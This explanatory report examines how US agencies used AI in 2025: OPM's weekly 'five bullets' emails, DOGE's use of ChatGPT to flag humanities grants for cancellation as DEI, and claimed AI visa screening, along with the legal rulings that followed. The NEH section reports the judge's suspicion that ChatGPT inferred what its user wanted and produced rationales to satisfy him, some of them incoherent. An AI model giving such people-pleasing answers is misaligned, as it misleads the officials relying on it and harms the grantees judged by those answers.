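In February 2025 Elon Musk threatened that any of the roughly two million US federal workers who did not answer an email would lose their job. Musk was then advising President Trump and leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative to cut federal spending and jobs. The email came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Its new leaders had arrived on 20 January, and four days later they could email every federal employee at once. They had skipped the agency's usual security checks to set this up, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025). On 28 January they used the system to send "Fork in the Road", which offered staff full pay until the end of September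 if they resigned.

On Saturday 22 February Musk wrote on X that employees would soon get an email asking what they had done that week. "Failure to respond will be taken as a resignation," he added. The email arrived about two hours later, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened*. OPM asked employees to reply with about five bullet points, copy in their managers, and leave out classified information, links and attachments. The deadline was 11.59 p.m. on Monday, one working day later. The email contained no threat and did not mention resignation. It also went to people outside the executive branch, including at least one federal judge.

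Over the weekend, officials at the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security told their staff not to reply, while Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Commerce and Interior told theirs to reply. Health and Human Services first told staff to reply, then told them to wait, and late on Monday said it did not expect replies. By then OPM had told agencies that answering was voluntary and that silence would not count as resignation, according to NPR's *Federal agencies still can't agree on 'What did you do last week?'* (2025).

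That evening OPM published a memo by its acting director, Charles Ezell, that contained neither assurance. In *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?*, Ezell (2025) told agencies to "review responses and evaluate nonresponses" and let them decide what to do about people who had not answered. He excused anyone who was on approved leave or had no access to email that Monday. The same evening Musk wrote that staff would get another chance, and that a second failure to respond would mean termination.

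OPM had also published a privacy assessment on 5 February, after employees sued over the email system. It stated seven times that replies to mass emails were voluntary, according to NPR's *'What did you do last week?' email stokes confusion and anger*. On 28 February the employees asked the court to penalise the government for contradicting the assessment. OPM replaced the assessment without notice the same day, FedScoop's *OPM quietly swapped out privacy assessment for governmentwide email system* reported. Under the new version, staff could still decline to answer, but the consequences would "vary depending on the particular email at issue".

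A second email that night made the five bullets due every Monday. Employees whose work was entirely secret could write "All of my activities are sensitive." Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee (2025) reported in *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments* that, according to the White House, fewer than half of federal workers had answered the first email. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his civilian staff 48 hours to comply and warned of "further review" if they didn't. The Pentagon dropped the requirement in May (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Drops Weekly 'Five Things' Email Requirement*), and OPM ended the practice across the government on 5 August. OPM's new director, Kupor (2025), wrote in *Supporting Agencies Through Change* that managers who found the lists useful could keep asking for them.

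### Why silence is not a resignation

Musk's threat to treat silence as resignation would not have held up in law, because resigning is the employee's choice. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, asks whether that choice was informed. A decision made "with blinders on", because the employee had wrong or insufficient information, is not binding. Some staff received the email with a label marking it as suspicious. The email did not mention resigning, and staff who looked up OPM's privacy assessment learned that they could opt out by not responding. In the terms of *Mullane*, employees had notice of the question but no proper notice of the consequences of not answering it.

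Calling the result a resignation would also have removed most of the employee's protection. Someone who resigns has no dismissal to appeal, so the board can consider only whether the resignation was voluntary. An agency that dismisses someone must follow a procedure, and the Constitution sets the minimum procedure for public employees with job security.

The leading case is *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill, a school security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The board found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without letting him respond. He later said he had believed the conviction was for a misdemeanour. Ohio law allowed the board to dismiss employees like him only for cause, and the Supreme Court held that this gave him a property interest in his job. Ohio could not take the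 job away without due process, even if the law that protected it also set a more limited procedure for dismissal.

The Court required notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance for the employee to give their side, in person or in writing, before the dismissal. These steps can be brief if a full hearing follows. The Court reasoned that the facts behind a dismissal are often in dispute, that dismissal may be the wrong response even when the facts are clear, and that the employer is most likely to listen before it has acted.

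An employee who did not reply may have been in hospital, or her manager may have told her not to answer. *What Did You Do Email* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a letter from members of Congress to agency heads, raised the case of staff who were locked out of their accounts because of DOGE's work on federal computer systems. A conversation with the employee would reveal any of these reasons, but a rule that treats silence as resignation skips that conversation.

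Federal law requires more than *Loudermill* does. Agencies must normally give most permanent employees 30 days' written notice and at least seven days to answer before dismissing them for misconduct. Probationary employees have much weaker rights, and the administration was dismissing many of them that same month.

A government can still ask its employees what they are doing. Just Security's author thought that an agency could probably demand such updates from its own staff, and might then discipline someone who refused, after notice and a chance to answer. But OPM did not employ most of the people it wrote to. Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, objected that the law leaves agencies to manage their own staff. Unions also argued in court that the email was in effect a new rule, which OPM could not issue without first inviting public comment. At the hearing on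 27 February, their lawyers concentrated on the dismissals of probationary staff and did not argue this claim, according to NPR's *Federal workers get a new email demanding their accomplishments* (2025).

### What became of the replies

On the day of the first deadline, three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News that the replies would go into an LLM, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". They said this plan was why OPM had told staff not to send links or attachments. OPM did not immediately answer when NBC asked whether humans would also review the replies, and the White House declined to comment (NBC Bay Area, *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*).

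Officials have since confirmed parts of this. OPM wrote in its replacement assessment, *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025), that its employees "programmatically evaluate responses", analyse their substance, and may use the responses to help make personnel decisions. The inspector general's auditors found that one specialist ran scripts on a workstation to send the emails and analyse the answers. Those scripts could have done anything from counting words to calling a language model.

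Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director in July, gave the most direct official answer on whether AI had analysed the emails. He told FedScoop (*OPM's Scott Kupor*) that the use was "very light", with "probably some summarization activity", though the work had begun months before he arrived. He also said that OPM had forwarded replies to any agency that wanted them, and that each agency could decide what to do with them.

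Software analysed the replies, and AI probably summarised some of them. No official has confirmed that a model judged anyone's job. Nobody outside knows which model OPM used, what its staff asked it to do, or whether the summaries described named people or whole offices. What the agencies did with the replies they received is also unclear.

If a model had misjudged an employee, the employee would have had little chance of finding out. OPM did not mention any automated analysis in the first email. Its assessment set out a way for employees to correct mistakes only in their own replies. They had no way to see or dispute a summary or label that software had attached to a reply.

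The number of replies explains why a central office would turn to a model. If a million people answer each week and each reply takes two minutes to read, OPM needs more than 800 full-time readers. A manager with ten staff needs twenty minutes a week and already knows what work the staff do.

### Counting acceptances of the resignation offer

A separate and more specific account of a language model reading federal workers' emails concerns the "Fork in the Road" offer. WIRED reported in May 2025, from materials its reporter had seen, that DOGE staff at OPM had used Llama 2 to classify the replies so that officials could count how many people had accepted. Llama 2 is a language model that Meta released in 2023 for others to run on their own computers. About 75,000 employees took the offer.

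Identifying who accepted the resignation offer is a reasonable job for a language model, because OPM had told employees to accept by replying with the word "Resign", so the answer was in the message. A simple word search would have found most acceptances, but it would also have counted people who wrote "I will not resign" or asked whether they would keep their health insurance if they resigned. A language model can usually tell these replies from acceptances, and officials can test it by comparing its results with their own reading of a few hundred replies.

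Mistakes can still hurt people. Suppose that 25,000 people replied only with questions or refusals, and that the model counted 1% of them as accepting. The list of resignations would then include 250 people who had not resigned. But each of them knows what they meant, so if OPM writes to everyone on the list to confirm, those 250 can correct the mistake before OPM acts on it.

A judgement that someone's work isn't mission-critical has none of these protections. The employee doesn't know the right answer, because it depends on what the government wants done and who else could do it. An official who reads the same five bullets can't check the answer either. If the official agreed with the model's output, that would show only that the same few lines had led to the same conclusion twice.

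### What five bullets can show

Some of the replies are public. The Department of Defense's *DoD GUIDANCE* (2025), a set of emails released by the department, includes one from a personnel security specialist who had, among other things, updated "the weekly clearance tracker", requested and downloaded cases, and carried out interviews. A model could infer from this that the writer helps to process security clearances, and could group the reply with similar ones, but it could not infer how many colleagues do the same work or what would happen if that work stopped for a month. The signature is the most telling detail, because it shows that the writer works for the squadron that flies the president's helicopters.

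The model would also need a definition of "mission-critical", and there was no agreed one. OPM asked what people had done in one week, which included a public holiday, but how much the government needs a job depends on what would go wrong without it. A safety inspector who checks equipment all week and finds no faults has little to report, but the country may badly need that inspector. The closest thing to an official standard is probably the lists agencies keep of staff who must keep working when Congress fails to fund the government. Those lists are based on a job's legal duties and its role in protecting life and property, which five bullets may not mention.

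Without the personnel file, a model would not have an employee's job description, past appraisals or length of service. It might take an empty list as a sign of idleness even when the employee was on administrative leave and could not lawfully have worked that week. The law requires agencies to rank staff partly by tenure in mass layoffs, so five bullet points could not have determined whom to lay off. Even officials with access to the files made serious mistakes. Around the same time, agencies dismissed staff who helped manage the nuclear stockpile and then tried to bring them back.

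Secrecy rules removed much of the potentially useful detail. The Securities and Exchange Commission made staff who replied pick their bullets from a spreadsheet list, according to FedScoop's *Agencies take cautious approaches to OPM email asking for list of accomplishments*. Health and Human Services asked its staff not to name colleagues, grants or contracts, and to assume that hostile foreigners would read their replies. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency sent staff sample answers. A model that treated specific detail as a sign of important work would tend to mark down people whose work was too sensitive to describe.

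Staff could also ask a chatbot to write their bullets and make a routine week sound essential. A lecturer at the National Defense University reported working on four research papers, "which may have included data analysis, literature review, or writing". People seldom describe their own week like that, and the phrase reads as if a chatbot had expanded a shorter note, though nothing in the released emails proves it. A model judging such replies would be assessing another model's prose, and employees who wrote their own bullets plainly might be rated lower.

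### The administration's case for the exercise

At a cabinet meeting on 26 February, Musk said people had "perhaps misinterpreted" the email as a performance review, when it was a "pulse-check review", according to Blaze News. He suspected that the government was paying people who were dead or did not exist, and thought any living employee could send a short reply. Trump said the roughly one million who had not answered were "on the bubble", meaning they might lose their jobs, according to Michigan Public's *Musk says federal workers should expect another round of 'pulse check' emails* (2025). OPM later told the auditors that emailing all staff at once would be entirely routine in most other organisations, and that it urgently needed to reach them.

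Taxpayers may reasonably expect federal employees to account for their time, and writing five bullet points takes a few minutes. If the aim was only to find out who was there, the content of the replies did not need to be judged, and the objections to having a model judge them would not apply.

The email was a poor way to find fictional or dead employees, and neither Musk nor Trump gave evidence that there were any. If 1,000 of the two million recipients were fictional or dead and none of them replied, they would make up one in a thousand of the million who didn't reply, a group that included FBI agents whose director had told them to wait. Anyone collecting a fictional employee's salary could also have replied for that employee. Asking supervisors to confirm that their staff exist and comparing the payroll with death records would have produced a much shorter list of suspects.

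The threat did harm even without mass dismissals for not replying. One employee told NPR that it felt "safer to respond" even though OPM had said replies were voluntary. The auditors thought that people who feared for their jobs might have rushed and included sensitive information. OPM had no procedure for detecting such information and could not tell the auditors whether anyone had sent classified material.

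## The humanities grants that ChatGPT sorted for cancellation

In early April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. The grants were worth over $100 million, and ChatGPT had written many of the reasons for cancelling them. Nobody outside the government knows what OPM's staff asked a model to do with federal workers' weekly emails, but in the NEH case a lawsuit forced officials to hand over the prompt, the answers and their own emails. The two DOGE staff members who ran the process also testified under oath.

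Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, that the cancellations were unlawful. The ruling covered two cases, one brought by three scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), and the other by the Authors Guild, a writers' association, and seven people who had lost grants. Many of the details also appear in ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is one side's argument but cites the same emails and testimony as the ruling.

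An NEH application normally goes through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for roughly two decades, could remember only "a couple" of earlier cancellations, and in those cases the recipient had broken the grant's terms. According to ACLS, 97% of the active grants had been cancelled 22 days after DOGE's staff first met the agency's leaders.

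### From short descriptions to a list

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. The orders did not define the term. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects.

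Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, from DOGE's "Small Agencies Team", met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or grant-making before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He had not searched for "white" or "heterosexual". He maintained that he later dropped this list, but on 3 April he emailed it to himself. The subject line was "Crazy grants", according to the index of exhibits published by ACLS (2026).

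On the day of that first meeting, Cavanaugh sent the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money had not yet been paid, and Cavanaugh thought the government could "presumably" claw it back. The aim was therefore clear before anyone at DOGE had seen the staff's ratings, which Wolfson sent the next day.

Fox put the grants that staff had rated "high" on his DEI list, along with some rated "medium" or "low". For those rated "N/A", he gave ChatGPT 1,162 short descriptions from the spreadsheet, each with the same prompt. The prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters that started with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation, and did not use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

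Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and testified that he did not know how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not open the applications, the project websites or the reviewers' comments. Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale".

Because Fox used the prompt on grants that staff had already cleared, ChatGPT could only add to the list. He could also have run the grants that staff had rated "low" through it and dropped any that got a "No", but he entered the grants on his staff-rated list as a plain "Yes". Every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted a judgment by agency staff, and Fox had no procedure for finding out which was right.

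### How much a "Yes" mattered

McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI, about 72% of the 1,477 on its final list. Staff had rated some of these grants, and ChatGPT flagged the rest. The opinion doesn't give separate counts, but the other totals allow an estimate. DOGE kept about 40 grants besides the 1,477 it cancelled, so it had considered about 1,517. If the 1,162 descriptions Fox submitted to ChatGPT all came from that pool, staff had flagged the other 355 or so. That leaves about 700 grants that ChatGPT flagged, or 60% of the descriptions it received.

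| Why DOGE cancelled the grant | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered "Yes" | about 700 (estimate) |
| NEH staff had connected it to DEI | about 355 (estimate) |
| Awarded under Biden, with no DEI flag | about 420 |
| Total | 1,477 |

The 420 unflagged grants were cancelled because of their award dates. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox presumed such grants wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities. The 40 or so grants that were kept were mostly archival projects, such as editions of the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

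DOGE kept about 9% of the roughly 460 grants that nobody had flagged. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT removed that small chance. If the 700 grants it flagged had survived at the same rate, about 60 more would have been saved. The true number is probably lower, because few of the flagged grants were for projects like the papers of a founding father. For most of the 700, ChatGPT supplied a reason for a cancellation DOGE would have made anyway. This fits Fox's testimony that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

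### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

Some answers seem to have followed from a single word. A whaling museum wanted money for an "inclusive, inquiry-based" exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton, and ChatGPT responded that an inclusive experience was in line with DEI principles. Applicants had good reason to use such language, because the law that created the NEH requires its chairperson to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. The museum's wording suited that law but counted against the application under Fox's prompt.

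Other answers had no visible connection to DEI. ChatGPT flagged an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry lobbied cities to rewrite their building codes, with an explanation that only restated the project and added "#DEI". That answer was about 175 characters long and included the phrase "This description", both of which the prompt prohibited. Anyone who compared the answers with the prompt would have had reason to distrust the column.

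ChatGPT flagged a project that planned discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan, because the project recognised those veterans' contributions. It cleared a project that planned forums for reading war literature, some for veterans and serving troops and others for people from West Texas, because that project "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the participants' ethnicity had made the difference. She also found hundreds of rationales that rested only on race, sex or another protected trait.

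She also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he was looking for reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy him. Given what courts know about such tools, she wrote, this would "hardly be surprising." The answer about the Roman laws fits this explanation well, since it doesn't refer to any group of people.

But the judge was speculating, and some of the record counts against her explanation. If the estimate above is right, ChatGPT answered "No" about 460 times, including to the grant about Texan veterans. A model that simply gave the answers its user seemed to want would have found a reason to say "Yes", such as a link to rural communities. The words "relate at all" in the prompt may explain as much as her theory does, because nearly any project about people relates in some way to an undefined idea of diversity. Running the same descriptions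 through a neutral question, or through a prompt that asked for reasons to keep each grant, could help separate the two explanations. Nobody in the case did this, though researchers have tested how much a question's wording changes a model's answer (see the later section).

Fox's prompt also required the "Yes" or "No" to come first. A language model writes its output in order, so unless he used a version that works through a question before answering, ChatGPT produced the verdict before any explanation. The explanation, limited to about twenty words, then had to fit the verdict. He would have done better to ask for the relevant facts first and the verdict last, although the prompt would still not have defined DEI.

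### The acting chairman's objections

On 31 March Fox emailed McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". He wrote that he would prefer McDonald to stay "on our side", and asked McDonald to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that nobody in the White House had pressed them, and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

McDonald replied about the "N/A" grants the next morning. He thought they were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He wrote that DOGE had "no justification" for cancelling a project if the rationale column showed no DEI component, and should let it continue. But he added that DOGE had made clear "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

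McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales he was reading. When lawyers showed him some of them in his deposition, he agreed that several made no sense. For example, ChatGPT had flagged a University of Minnesota project to digitise flap books, old volumes with parts that lift up, for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". He testified that this mischaracterised the grant and that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. If he had known that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, he might have objected to all of them instead of asking DOGE to spare the grants with the weakest ones.

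He was not a consistent opponent, though. He had understood that the aim was a "clean slate", and his agency had been preparing to cancel the grants its own staff had flagged. In his deposition he said he had been "the final decider", which was also the government's position. McMahon did not accept this, partly because of his email and partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

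Fox had the power to overrule ChatGPT, but neither he nor the government could name one case where he had disagreed with a "Yes" and spared the grant. McDonald often disagreed with it but had no power to act on his view.

### Notices without the reasons

Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April, from an address outside the NEH's official email system. Someone at DOGE had typed McDonald's signature. Fox and a DOGE lawyer had drafted the text, which was nearly the same for everyone. It told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and failed to comply with its own terms, and that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It claimed that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notification process, and invited "only urgent questions".

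No grantee received the sentence in the rationale column, so a museum director reading the notice could not tell whether DOGE objected to the subject, the date of the award or something the museum had done. Agency staff could not help much either. The NEH's chief information officer wrote to one group of grantees that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

Grantees learned the rest through the courts. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a proper search in December 2025, and officials then produced about 3,700 more documents. Some evidence was probably still lost, because officials had used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this, since the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown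 that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. A scholar who had lost a summer stipend could hardly have paid for such a search alone.

### The ruling

McMahon granted judgment to the plaintiffs without a trial, on three grounds. The simplest was that DOGE had no authority. Congress gave power over NEH grants to the chairperson, and the president's orders made DOGE an adviser to agency heads. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". She concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions, and called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf".

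McMahon also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may choose its own message, but the NEH funds other people's work, and officials may not take that funding away because they dislike the views the work expresses. The government admitted that it had cancelled grants for their perceived connection to DEI. McMahon held that it was also unlawful to cancel the others because Biden's administration had awarded them, since this penalized perceived political association.

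The third ground was equal protection, the rule that government may not treat people differently by race, religion, sex or similar traits without a very strong justification. Fox's testimony did much to weaken the government's defense on this ground. One flagged grant was for a documentary on the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that this was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

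The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint-based sorting, and Fox had testified that its answers were only an "intermediary step". McMahon held that a model's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them. She compared the government's argument to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it," and to the excuses of lawyers who file briefs with invented cases. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale.

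She called many of ChatGPT's flags incoherent, but held that it made no difference whether a grant really had to do with DEI, because DOGE had cancelled it for that supposed reason. A more accurate model would have made the spreadsheet easier to defend, but the cancellations would still have breached the Constitution.

The government also argued more broadly that it need not pay for every kind of speech, and that a newly elected administration may change what it funds, favour merit and cut waste. McMahon accepted that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But these grants had already been awarded, and nobody at DOGE had assessed their merit. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), but in that case Congress itself had barred the use of family-planning money in programmes that offered abortion. Congress had set no such limit on the NEH, and had told it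 to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

### What the ruling leaves open on procedure

McMahon did not decide whether the grantees had received due process in the sense of notice, reasons and a chance to answer. The Due Process Clause appears in her opinion only because courts read a guarantee of equal protection into it. By then the plaintiffs had no claim about procedure before her. The closest was the Authors Guild's claim that DOGE had cancelled grants en masse without considering each one, which it brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. McMahon left that claim undecided because winning it would have given the plaintiffs no further relief.

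Her three grounds would not cover every careless use of a model. If a lawfully appointed chairperson asked a language model which grantees were behind schedule and canceled every grant it named without opening a file, none of the grounds would apply, because lateness is neither a viewpoint nor a race and the chairperson has the authority to cancel grants. A scholar whom the model had confused with someone else would have to rely on procedural due process or the Administrative Procedure Act, and this case does not settle either claim.

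It is also uncertain whether the Constitution protects a research grant as property. In *Loudermill*, a job counted because state law allowed dismissal only for cause. Grantees could point to federal rules that limit when an agency may end an award and give them a chance to object. The government could answer that the same rules let an agency, so far as the law allows, end an award that no longer serves its priorities, a much looser standard than "for cause".

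If a grant does qualify, the *Mathews* factors favour the grantees whom ChatGPT flagged. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian with a $60,000 award, alleged that he had no other income when it was cancelled because its terms barred him from teaching during the grant period. The risk of error was high, since NEH staff had cleared the grants that Fox submitted. A useful safeguard would have taken little work. Fox already had a sentence for each flagged grant and was emailing every grantee, so he could have included the sentence and allowed a week for replies. The Historic Albany Foundation could then have asked why restoring a Dutch colonial house counted as DEI. The claim of urgency was also weak, given the source of the pressure.

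A reply would have helped only if the person reading it was willing to change the decision. Fox defended the Colfax flag under oath, and he and Cavanaugh had already dismissed objections from the agency's own head. Those grantees needed an impartial decider more than better notice. A reply would not have helped the 420 grantees whose grants DOGE cancelled because of the award date, since the date was correct.

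### Winning without being paid

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and tell every affected grantee about her decision, and she barred it from using the cancellations to justify spending the money elsewhere. She wrote that nothing in the injunction "requires the immediate payment of grant funds". The NEH may still act against a grant on lawful, individual grounds.

She stopped there because of a dispute over which court can hear these cases. The government argued that a cancelled grant is a broken contract, and that claims for money under a federal contract belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court had twice taken a similar view of cancelled grants in emergency orders in 2025, and the Authors Guild conceded that those orders appeared to rule out its claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. McMahon reasoned that constitutional claims are different because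 the Court of Federal Claims can neither hear them nor issue an injunction. This part of her ruling is probably the most vulnerable on appeal, since it depends on how far those brief emergency orders reach.

Other judges have also distinguished between cancelling the government's action and making it pay. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reported in August that a federal appeals court had ruled against the administration's freeze on thousands of climate and infrastructure grants but held that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out.

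Humanities grantees may therefore need a second lawsuit to get their money, and the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has another suit pending over the same facts. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of his $60,000 grant, so he would be suing for the last $10,000. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write her book on a temple theft. Her grant year was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before McMahon ruled.

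## The US visa revocations said to rest on AI screening

On 6 March 2025, senior US State Department officials told the news site Axios that they were starting an AI-driven effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas. They disclosed the AI themselves, whereas officials in the humanities grants case kept quiet about ChatGPT until a lawsuit exposed it. Lawsuits over the visa revocations have so far mostly shown analysts working through names from a website.

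Officials called the effort "Catch and Revoke". According to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, it included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. One official thought a post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. Axios did not report which software officials would use, who would check its results, or how it would treat someone who quoted Hamas to condemn the group.

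Secretary of State Marco Rubio had used the name a week earlier, in a cable to more than 200 diplomatic posts. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the federal judge who later examined the cable (Young, 2025) quoted its instruction that consular officers use law enforcement systems to "vigilantly monitor" visa holders and generally revoke the visa of anyone caught misusing one. The quoted passages do not mention AI.

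### Where the names came from

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued on 25 March 2025 to stop what they saw as a policy of deporting students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. Their case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to a nine-day trial that July, where officials who had run the investigations testified.

One was Peter Hatch, who heads the intelligence office of an investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In early March his superiors told him to review the more than 5,000 entries on Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the US, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not known of the site. His usual analysts could not have handled that many names quickly, so ICE reassigned others from counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade. More names came from Betar, another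 pro-Israel group, and from lists that senior officials handed down.

The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the 5,000. Politico found that Canary Mission had flagged more than 75 of about 100 people who had reports written about them, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department launches "Catch and Revoke" initiative to revoke visas of students*. So this private website did most of the triage. Young made no finding on whether its entries were true. Hatch's analysts looked for "indicators" of support for terrorism, which nobody had defined for them, and he testified that they did not judge whether a person actually supported terrorism.

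The officials above them mostly relied on their work, so several officials handled each file but it was investigated only once. Andre Watson, another ICE official, signed letters he had not written, asking the State Department to act. John Armstrong, the department's top consular official, used only those letters and the reports when he advised Rubio that Mahmoud Khalil and Yunseo Chung, two Columbia University protesters with green cards, were deportable. In the case of Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, State Department staff looked for independent information, found none, and deferred to ICE.

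Rümeysa Öztürk's file got a careful reading. She was a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper urging Tufts to divest from companies with ties to Israel. ICE linked her to a student group that Tufts had suspended, because an organisation she belonged to had made the same demands. Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, noticed that ICE had given no evidence that she had done anything antisemitic or supported terrorism. He told Armstrong that he could still revoke her visa at his discretion, on the "totality of the circumstances", and Armstrong did so the same day. Software could easily make the mistake of assuming guilt by association. A human reviewer caught it here, but Armstrong could still revoke the visa because the rule did not require the accusation to be true.

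Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by deliberately chilling the speech of non-citizens. A government lawyer had told him that the alleged policy was "a product of the imagination", according to NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*. Young set the policy aside in January 2026. The appeal is awaiting argument, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page kept by the Knight Institute, which represents the professors.

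### Whether a language model read anyone's posts

Young mentions no AI tool in describing where the names came from or how the analysts worked. ICE's decision to take analysts off counterterrorism suggests that it had no software it trusted to read 5,000 people's posts. This evidence is only indirect, and the analysts could have used software for parts of the job. The trial also dealt mainly with ICE's investigations, not with any reviews the State Department ran itself.

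A second lawsuit targets the technology more directly. In October 2025 the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other unions with many foreign members at universities sued over the monitoring of social media. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search the online speech of every visa holder in the country. It cites the Axios article for its statement that Catch and Revoke includes AI-assisted reviews. It also quotes an ICE purchasing document, which praises a commercial product for finding patterns that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". ICE evidently buys software to analyse online data, but the quotation does not show that anyone used the product on students' posts or that it contains a language model.

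The suit has not yet produced the government's own records on this. On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions had standing, refused to dismiss the suit, and told the government to answer by 16 October. In mid-November, his ruling was still the last entry on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*.

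The claim that AI read students' social media accounts rests on what unnamed officials told Axios. Neither Young's account of the investigations nor the unions' description of Catch and Revoke shows that a language model read any particular person's posts, and neither identifies a model, prompt or result.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, guessed at the time that "AI-driven" meant keyword searches, which make "rudimentary mistakes" (Democracy Now!'s *Catch and Revoke*). In 2017, ICE had sought something more ambitious: machine-learning software that could assess visa applicants from their social media and produce leads for deportation. Fifty-four experts objected that no computational method could reliably assess the traits ICE wanted to measure. ICE dropped the software in 2018 because no company could supply it, and instead hired people to read accounts for $50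 million over five years (the Brennan Center's *Timeline of Social Media Monitoring for Vetting*).

A language model could now do much of that reading, and would probably be better than a keyword search at telling a quotation from an endorsement. But the experts also objected to what the software was meant to detect, and that objection still holds. Armstrong testified that he had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism and relied on a "common understanding". Without a settled definition, officials cannot check whether a model's answers are right. Many of its flags would also be wrong if what it was looking for were rare.

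### 1.3 million names and a crime database

A separate screening that spring is much better documented, because students sued within days and officials had to explain it in court. ICE tracks foreign students in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), which universities update. A student needs an active record to study and work. Watson testified in April 2025 that 10 to 20 staff had run the names of about 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI index that police use, and found about 6,400 matches. ICE terminated roughly 4,700 student records in the first months of the year, most of them after this search.

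The index did not reliably identify people who had broken the rules. It includes people whom police arrested but never charged, people whose charges a court dismissed, and missing persons. Akshar Patel, who was studying information systems in Texas, matched because police had stopped him for reckless driving in 2018, though prosecutors dropped the charge. Suguru Onda, a Japanese doctoral student at Brigham Young University, had two speeding tickets and a dismissed citation for catching too many fish. When the American Immigration Lawyers Association collected 327 reports from affected students and recent graduates, about a third of those who had dealt with the police had never faced charges or had seen the case dropped, and two had gone to the police to report domestic violence.

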